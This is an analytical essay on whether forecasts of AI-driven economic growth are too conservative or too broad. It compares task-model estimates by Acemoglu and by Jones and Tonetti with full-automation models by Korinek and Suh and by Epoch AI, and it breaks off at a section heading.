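# Are forecasts of AI-driven economic growth too conservative or too broad?

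## The forecasts and the two complaints about them

Forecasts of AI-driven economic growth estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to an economy's output, usually over the next ten to twenty years. Universities, central banks, investment banks and research institutes have published many of them since OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and the results differ widely. The American economy has lately grown at about 2 percent a year. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. A model built by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives total growth of about 30 percent a year by 2035.

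Some critics think the standard forecasts are too conservative because they leave out what very capable AI would do. Others think the range of forecasts is too broad, because no outcome could count against a range that runs from near-stagnation to an economy that doubles every three years. Much of the dispute concerns transformative AI and explosive growth. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Explosive growth means that output grows about ten times faster than the recent norm, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more.

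### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the same total for the world. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises only when an economy gets more out of the workers, machines and buildings it has. A standard piece of growth accounting ties these together:

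growth of output ≈ growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

A gain in TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital, and in the long run output rises by about 1/(1 − α) times the original gain, where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. That share is about a third, which makes the multiple about 1.5. Two forecasters who agree about AI can therefore publish figures that differ, one 50% higher than the other, because one reports output and the other TFP. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates with their assumptions. The OECD's estimate illustrates the difference, with AI adding 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity.

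A level effect raises the economy's output once, while a growth effect permanently raises its growth rate. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek separated the two in a 2023 projection. They assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, which raises output by 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent over ten years. With baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year, this level effect leaves productivity nearly 60 percent higher after twenty years, instead of about a third higher. They then added one percentage point to the growth rate, reasoning that more efficient cognitive workers also innovate faster, and output nearly doubled over the twenty years. Beyond that point, the gain from the level effect remains 18 percent, while the gain from faster growth keeps increasing.

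The published numbers also differ in whether they are forecasts of what will happen or conditional forecasts of what will happen if a stated event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and about 400 ordinary Americans between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group forecast American growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2030. The experts' conditional forecast was about 4 percent, assuming that AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If AI does not get that far, nobody can score the conditional forecast for accuracy.

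A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, usually without giving a probability. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme. It states each result relative to a no-AI path, the course output would have taken without AI.

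### The range on one scale

Some of these forecasts look less extreme than they are when expressed as growth rates. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. At 5.4 percent it takes 13 years, at 15.4 percent a little under 5, and at 30 percent about 2.6. (Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives four and a half years for the extreme scenario, which is what 15.4 percent yields if growth compounds continuously rather than annually.) In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, people would be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

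Two of the best-known high figures come from models of very broad automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. The 30 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which models a world economy where spending on computing power leads to automation, and automation pays for more computing power.

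The table converts five figures into AI's addition to annual growth. For the two highest, it subtracts what the sources treat as ordinary growth, about 2 percent for Korinek and Suh and 3 percent for Epoch AI. The last column is calculated as if the addition lasted ten years, an assumption made only for comparison.

| Source | Quantity | As published | AI's addition, points a year | After ten years, against the no-AI path |
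|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | TFP, US | at most 0.71% over ten years | 0.07 | 0.7% higher |
| OECD (2024) | TFP, US | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% higher |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity, US | just under 1.5 points a year for ten years, after widespread adoption | 1.5 | 16% higher |
| Korinek and Suh | Output, model economy | 18% a year once machines can do everything | 16 | about 4 times as high |
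| *GATE* | Gross world product | 30% a year by 2035 | 27 | about 10 times as high |

Part of this spread comes from the units, and a careless comparison can understate the gap as well as overstate it. In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary, Shenk compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with Korinek's 18 percent and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71 percent covers ten years, while the 18 percent covers one. Acemoglu's yearly figure is 0.071 percent, which makes the gap about 250-fold. Two further corrections reduce it to roughly 150-fold. The 18 percent is total growth, so AI's part is closer to 16 points, and Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, which the multiplier of 1.5 converts to about 0.11 points of output. The two numbers still apply to different periods, since Acemoglu averages over the coming decade and Korinek and Suh describe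 a steady state after full automation, which their baseline AGI scenario reaches in twenty years.

Cunningham's list needs the same care, because it puts estimates for GDP, world product, TFP and labour productivity in one column headed "annual excess growth". He lists Goldman Sachs at 1.5 percent and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, at 2.5. The Bank's economists assumed 1.5 points of productivity growth, based partly on Goldman Sachs's work, and ran it through a model with investment and links between industries, which put GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years. The Bank's higher figure is therefore not independent evidence that AI will do more. The estimates also differ in what they count as "AI". Cunningham lists the McKinsey Global Institute at 0.1 to 0.6 points a year, while Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in May 2024, quotes the same institute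 at 3 to 4.

None of this removes the disagreement, because the difference between TFP and output accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the gap between the forecasts is a hundred times that.

### Too conservative

Many low estimates assume that AI stays roughly as capable as it was when measured. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object that these estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, not future ones. They attribute the wide range of forecasts largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Acemoglu, defending the narrower view in Project Syndicate, grants that nobody can confidently predict what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but argues that most effects within a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. The strength of this defence depends on how much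 counts as "improvements".

O'Neill and colleagues seem right about the low estimates but only partly right about the range. People who assume very capable AI do not necessarily forecast growth of 18 or 30 percent. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast about 4 percent. In simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, the economy grows 3.8 points a year faster on average (median 2.6) if autonomous AI can replace workers completely than if AI remains a tool. RAND treats this difference as an upper bound. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI's capabilities but still regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Assuming strong AI raises the estimate from a fraction of a point to a few points, and anything higher has to come from assumptions about the economy.

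The most important of those is how far machines can replace people. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving, and he sets that share at 4.6 percent, so the result cannot be large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows how much the inputs matter. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other inputs and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Korinek has a more fundamental objection, which is to how Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones, where success is plain to see, and hard ones such as diagnosis or teaching, where success depends on context. Korinek thinks difficulty is a continuum and AI keeps advancing to harder tasks. In his model with Suh, AI can reach even the hardest ones.

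Critics also point to what the standard estimates omit. Goldman Sachs left out robots, along with outdoor and physical work. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which puts the gain at 1.5 percent of GDP by 2035, excludes new products and better quality. Estimates built on the automation of today's tasks also miss research feedback, in which AI speeds up research, including the research that improves AI. The same criticism applies at the top of the table. Epoch AI's *GATE* warns that leaving out progress in technologies other than AI might make its own estimate "excessively conservative". But it also assumes that software alone can replace human labour in every task, when in practice it would often need robots, and Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* admits that some of the resulting predictions are unrealistic. With the default settings, the optimal AI investment for 2025 alone is about $25 trillion.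 Omissions can bias a forecast in either direction, so it is not enough to count them.

Forecasters also tend to expect the future to resemble the recent past. Economists at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and other firms expect American growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). AI enters their outlooks mainly as investment spending and share prices. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output sped up markedly over the last 10,000. Anyone who starts from the shorter record will find 30 percent growth absurd. The bank economists can fairly reply that they were asked to forecast only the next year.

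### Too broad

When forecasters add explosive outcomes to satisfy critics who find them too cautious, they widen a range that Shenk complains is already useless. He writes that no treasury, central bank or legislature can prepare for futures that run from 0.1 to 30 percent of added growth a year.

In forecasting, calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast's range of likely outcomes is. A forecast that growth will lie between 0 and 30 percent will almost certainly be right, but it is too broad to be useful to a finance minister.

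But no single forecaster has said that. The range combines different people's forecasts, several of which are quite precise. Acemoglu's, for example, would be wrong if AI raised American TFP by 3 percent by 2034. So the complaint that nothing could contradict the range applies to anyone who adopts all of it as a forecast, but not to most of the individual forecasts in it. Wide disagreement among precise forecasts is a reason to find out which is right. Shenk concludes this too, and proposes watching wages, adoption and research output for signs of which mechanism is at work.

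Scenarios are more open to the complaint of being too broad. Anthropic's set puts American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion and attaches no probability to any of them, so a result of $35 trillion would not prove the set wrong. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, and Financial Express had to explain that the figure was not a prediction. The company defends the model as a way to work out the consequences of assumptions. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's online tool, lets users enter their own assumptions about AI and see the economy these imply. That is useful, but users must still judge which assumptions are likely.

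*GATE* has the same difficulty. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, so the highest entry in the table is not his own forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On not feeling the AGI*, worries that Epoch AI, by ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, has left out what people most need to know, which is what to expect if there is no takeoff. Epoch AI's researchers have since run the model with investor uncertainty, obstacles to workers changing jobs, and an adjustment for research benefits that investors do not capture. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth still reaches 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The additions do not include regulation or law, so this result answers a different objection from Mowshowitz's.

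The other complaint is about dates. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after widespread adoption, and its economists note that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, once half of businesses had adopted the technology, so slow growth in 2028 would not contradict the forecast. Those who expect explosive growth can likewise respond to any weak year by saying that they were describing a trajectory. Korinek does offer a date, saying in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, diffusion (the spread of AI into actual work) and productivity gains are moving. Anthropic's economists add that unrelated shocks could obscure the early signals, and that the scenarios separate more clearly only towards 2030.

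Moll and Imas have gone furthest in committing to a forecast, by betting money on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas call rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet has an end date and anyone can check the result, but the threshold is generous to them. They could still win if growth reached 12 percent in one year, even though that would count heavily against their argument.

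## Task models that find small gains, and what their critics change

Most of the low forecasts come from task models, which treat the economy as a long list of tasks that people or machines carry out. In these models, a new technology affects the economy by making some tasks cheaper. Acemoglu reaches his low figure by arguing that over ten years AI will make only a few tasks cheaper, and those only moderately. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, make the much bolder assumption that machines take over most tasks, including those in research. They find that the remaining human tasks can still hold back total output for decades. An objection to one of these arguments often does not apply to the other.

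### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP become a tenth cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 percent more from the same inputs. Hence:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

To find the share, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from work by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could do. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it. Weighting occupations by their wages, he finds that exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the economy. Automating an exposed task is not always profitable. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks in computer vision, and Acemoglu applies this figure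 to every kind of AI, which gives a share of 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent.

The cost saving comes from two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that people with ChatGPT finished writing assignments 40 percent faster, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a gain of 14 percent for customer service agents with an AI assistant. The average, 27 percent, is a saving on labour, which makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.

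Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (The 0.71 percent in the earlier table comes from the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of 57 percent would account for the difference.) Acemoglu puts capital's share of income at 43 percent, so with extra investment, the 0.66 percent TFP gain becomes a GDP gain of 0.66/0.57 = 1.16 percent. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, he gets a GDP gain of up to 1.56 percent.

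His own checks change the result little. Including an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, raises the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. The figure he finds most reasonable is lower, at 0.53 percent, because he assumes AI saves only about a quarter as much on the tasks he classes as hard.

The multiplication is sound, but the inputs come from studies of early tools. The programmers used an assistant built on GPT-3, and the writers used ChatGPT-3.5. Acemoglu concedes that extending the computer-vision figure to all of AI is "not an innocuous step". He also leaves out AI's effect on science, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this omits the most important channel, since even a moderate shift towards computing-heavy research could double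 productivity growth. The formula has no term for research, so better estimates of its existing inputs would not resolve this objection.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and reconsider each input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, lowest | Aghion and Bunel, preferred | Aghion and Bunel, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
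| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The tenfold gap between the preferred figure and Acemoglu's is the product of three factors: 3 from exposure, about 2.2 from profitability and about 1.5 from the larger saving.

The change to exposure is the weakest of the three. The 60 percent figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require rather than at individual tasks. A measure that broad probably includes a lot of work where AI helps only a little, yet Aghion and Bunel apply the same 40 percent saving to all of it. With Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure and Aghion and Bunel's figures for everything else, the gain is 0.23 points a year.

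Their criticism of the profitability estimate is stronger. The 23 percent figure reflects what AI cost at the time of the study, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Besiroglu and Hobbhahn estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and at that rate about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu had already argued in his paper that cheaper chips do not make a task equally cheaper, because programming and data also cost money. Company data could settle this if it showed what share of exposed tasks firms hand to AI when they pay the full cost. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) comes closer to such evidence by using the same two factors with more recent studies of businesses that have adopted AI.

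Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect from history. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007. If AI does as much, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points until firms have finished adopting it. This is a useful benchmark, but it assumes that AI is about as important as electricity or computers, which a forecast ought to establish.

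The formula caps the gain at 57 percent, labour's whole share of costs, even if AI could do every task and made all labour free. An economy that needed no workers could grow far beyond that. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. For large changes, the result depends on how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

### What free tasks are worth

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, doing more of one task cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. A hospital with unlimited free software still needs nurses, so nursing is a weak link.

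With σ = 0.5, the economy behaves like a job whose stages follow one another, and a stage's share of income corresponds to its share of the time. If a stage with share s becomes instantaneous and its workers stop working, the job takes 1 − s of the time it used to, so output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If those workers join the remaining stages instead, those stages have 1/(1 − s) times as many people, and output rises to 1/(1 − s)² times its old level.

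Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If workers receive 62 percent of all income and 60 percent of their pay is for cognitive work, then cognitive labour's share of income, s, is about 0.37. The table shows what happens if software or cognitive labour becomes free, and how much extra growth would result if the change took ten years or fifty.

| What becomes free (σ = 0.5) | Freed inputs | Total gain in output | Extra growth over ten years, % a year | Extra growth over fifty years, % a year |
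|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | stay put | 2% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Software | move to other tasks | 4% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Cognitive labour | stay put | 59% | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Cognitive labour | move to other tasks | 154% | 9.8 | 1.9 |

The same technical achievement adds either almost 10 percent a year to growth or less than 2 percent, depending only on how long it takes. In both cases the gain is also a one-time rise in the level of output, so the extra growth stops when the last cognitive task has become free.

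For other elasticities, output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level if the freed inputs are not moved to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. With σ = 0.3 and cognitive labour at a third of GDP, they find that making machines infinitely productive at all cognitive work would raise GDP by only about 18 percent. This estimate assumes that the people who did this work contribute nothing elsewhere. If those people moved to other tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the gain would be nearly 80 percent.

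Jones gives a similar figure in a summer 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, Jones calculates that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that result with σ = 0.2 if nobody moves. If everyone moves, the gain is about 140 percent. A tax lawyer cannot become an electrician overnight, so the actual gain lies between these figures, but over several decades the higher one seems the better guide.

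The case for a low σ is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole, which published estimates put at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower still, because the published figures also reflect firms' freedom to automate more tasks. They also note that computing has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, yet the share of American business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it and the share would have risen. A strong rise in that share in the coming years would mean that AI is either a better substitute than earlier computers or taking over tasks faster, and both would count against a forecast of slow growth.

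### Automation since 1950

The elasticity determines how much a given amount of automation is worth. To find out how fast automation proceeds, Jones and Tonetti turn to the past. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

General improvement includes the rate at which people get better at their tasks, along with gains that help both people and machines. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that general improvement contributed at most −0.1 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. By this estimate, almost all of the growth came from using machines, which improve quickly, in place of people, who improve slowly.

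In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. If they had automated no more after 1987, the loss would have been 50 to 57 percent in car making, retail and software. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, puts the loss for growth in general at "around half".

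All of this depends on knowing what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them. They call this a "heroic measurement". The resulting share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the explanation of past growth largely disappears. The estimated advantage was 5 points or more in an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February. It is 3 or more across all sectors in the version of 29 March, whose title page carries a warning that the numbers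 may change.

### The simulated paths

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas. Research uses part of the economy's output. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, and better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as in ordinary production. Automation therefore leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Weak links slow this loop, because people still have to do some of the research. The model also assumes that each new idea is harder to find than the last.

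The model produces different forecasts for two rates of progress. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, income per person is about 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above in 2060, and annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

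Jones and Tonetti also vary whether automation is ever complete. On the slow path, growth eventually explodes if machines come to do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth falls back towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so the forecast for 2040 is precise, but growth statistics could not test the claim about an eventual explosion in most readers' lifetimes.

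The fast path is easier to test, and its dates already look wrong. It starts in 2020 with 4.2 percent growth, about twice the recent U.S. rate. The length of the process is more informative than the dates. Even if every machine improves as computers do, the explosion comes about forty years after the start.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. In the case where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it, growth explodes if Φ is above one. They approximate it from the data:

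Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of about 4 percent, it is about 2. An automation rate of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7 would put private business over the threshold. Since the 1.7 percent comes from ChatGPT's judgement of seven decades of work, the model is a poor guide to whether growth will eventually explode. It is a better guide to the next few decades, because growth accelerates slowly at first on either side of the threshold.

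### The dispute over pace and bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds the accounting of past growth reasonable but doubts that we can infer much about AI from it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Jones also says in talks that weak links are the source of scarcity and earn high returns. But firms have had this incentive since 1950, and the estimated automation rate in private business has stayed near 2 percent a year, slowing slightly since 2000. Coey's argument depends on AI making bottlenecks easier to remove than earlier technology did. If it does, productivity should start to rise faster in the work that has lagged furthest behind.

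Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, as a third way of doing a task besides people and ordinary machines. Firms could add more of them by investing, so their number would not be limited by the slow growth of the human workforce. But Jones and Tonetti show that, in their model, a new way of doing a task has the same effect as a more productive machine, because firms use whichever is cheapest. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that are holding it back.

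Coey's point about people and AI working together is stronger. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines do a task, and that people improve at 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI makes nurses or managers better at the tasks they keep, that rate is too low. In the long run, the rate at which people improve sets the growth rate of an economy where some tasks always need people. Output per hour in the tasks people keep can be measured, and trials of AI tools already measure something close to it. Coey's remaining objections, that AI may improve itself and make research more efficient, concern research feedback. He admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

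Peter McCluskey, writing on his blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026, accepts most of the model but disputes the pace. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In the later version of the paper he discusses, σ is 0.2 and growth reaches 13 percent by then in the fastest scenario. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030, and that human labour will then no longer be the weak link. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show the change he expects.

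The model quantifies this disagreement. While labour's and capital's shares of income are stable, growth of income per person is roughly the rate at which people improve, plus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ = 0.3, growth of 10 percent requires firms to automate nearly 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth of 30 percent requires about a fifth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the past rate was 1.7 percent. A forecast of explosive growth within fifteen years therefore implies a very large increase in the automation rate, which should be visible in workplaces well before 2040.

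McCluskey's evidence for such a break is a graph by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. That length has risen quickly, and he claims that the pattern extends to physical work by robots. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so that claim needs separate evidence. He also says that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth, but he expects energy to limit growth after 2030. σ would then still matter, because energy would replace labour as the scarce input.

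Jones answers the argument from rapid progress by pointing out that some tasks have seen rapid progress before. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. In his February talk, Jones also cited radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

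These examples show that automating part of a job need not replace the worker, but not how long people will keep doing the other parts. Jones and Tonetti rely on judgement for that. They expect people to go on rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and comforting patients with dementia for at least several decades. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he expects the change to take about thirty years instead of five.

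## Models in which AI replaces labour throughout production

The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model hold growth back because people have to do the remaining tasks. An economy can turn its output into more machines but not into more people, and human labour is the most important input limited in this way. If machines could do every task, this limit would disappear, and under standard growth theory, growth could then be several times faster than today's.

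### Growth when labour is accumulable

In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps buying machines for the same number of workers gets less and less out of each machine. Output per unit of capital falls until all saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment, and further growth has to come from better technology or more workers. If machines also do the workers' jobs, each new batch of machines brings its own workforce. Output per unit of capital then stops falling, and in the long run:

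growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into investment, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, households save 56 percent of output, and a tenth of all capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18, or 18 percent a year, even without new inventions. These numbers follow from Korinek and Suh's settings and produce the 18 percent in the earlier table.

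Even with full automation, growth in this model depends heavily on the saving rate. Households save 56 percent because machines earn such a high return. If they saved 30 percent, growth would be 5 percent, and if they saved 20 percent, which is closer to what Western countries have saved, long-run growth would be zero.

Workers' savings fund part of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages also cuts this funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that rapid automation can undermine its own financing in this way. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income can fund further automation on their own. Shifting income from workers to the owners of machines can bring that point closer, even if it lowers output at the margin, provided that the owners reinvest enough.

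Whether growth is explosive also depends on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, hold technology constant, divide investment between AI workers and ordinary capital, and find that output grows by more than 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is $15,000. They estimate that an AI worker actually costs $15,000 as well, based on chip prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is within the range they cite, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. But chip prices halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker to a sixteenth within a decade.

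The calculation ignores depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI workers and capital wear out at 30 percent a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent. Their cost estimate assumes that chips last three years, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. They also give a second argument for explosive growth, in which research feedback keeps growth accelerating.

In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation combined with capital accumulation can make output infinite in finite time. This can happen even if capital and labour complement each other at any given level of automation, because as data and capital accumulate, machines take over more of the tasks that held output back.

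### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The difficulty of the most demanding task a machine can do grows at a steady exponential rate, as computing power has. Machines eventually do every human task if there is an upper limit to how demanding those tasks are; otherwise, some always remain for people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5.

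| Scenario | Tasks automated | Long-run growth, % a year | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | about 2 | rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | all within 20 years | 18 | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | all within 5 years | 18 | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | a large share quickly, the rest slowly | about 2 | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

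The paper gives the 18 percent growth rate for the baseline AGI scenario. The growth formula does not include the date of full automation, so the aggressive scenario must reach the same rate, only sooner. In the last scenario, growth returns to about 2 percent because the remaining tasks are automated at the same slow rate as in business as usual.

Wages collapse because workers compete with machines that do the same job, so their pay falls to the cost of using a machine. With Korinek and Suh's settings, that is a little over a third of the starting wage. This can happen before machines can do everything, once so few tasks require humans that some people have to do work that machines can also do.

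Growth can still be very fast without full automation. If some tasks always remain for humans and saving stays at its high long-run rate, growth in the model depends on the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. At 1 percent, output and wages grow by 2 percent a year. At 9 percent, both grow by 18 percent. Above 9 percent, capital cannot keep up with automation and wages grow more slowly. If firms automate more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there. Jones and Tonetti put the historical automation rate at 1.7 percent, so the fast-growth scenarios, like McCluskey's forecast, require automation to become several times faster.

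The 18 percent figure also assumes that every input can be accumulated. When Korinek and Suh assign a tenth of income to an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and growth eventually stops. Better technology could offset the scarcity, but this version of the model includes no technological progress other than automation.

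### How GATE connects spending to automation

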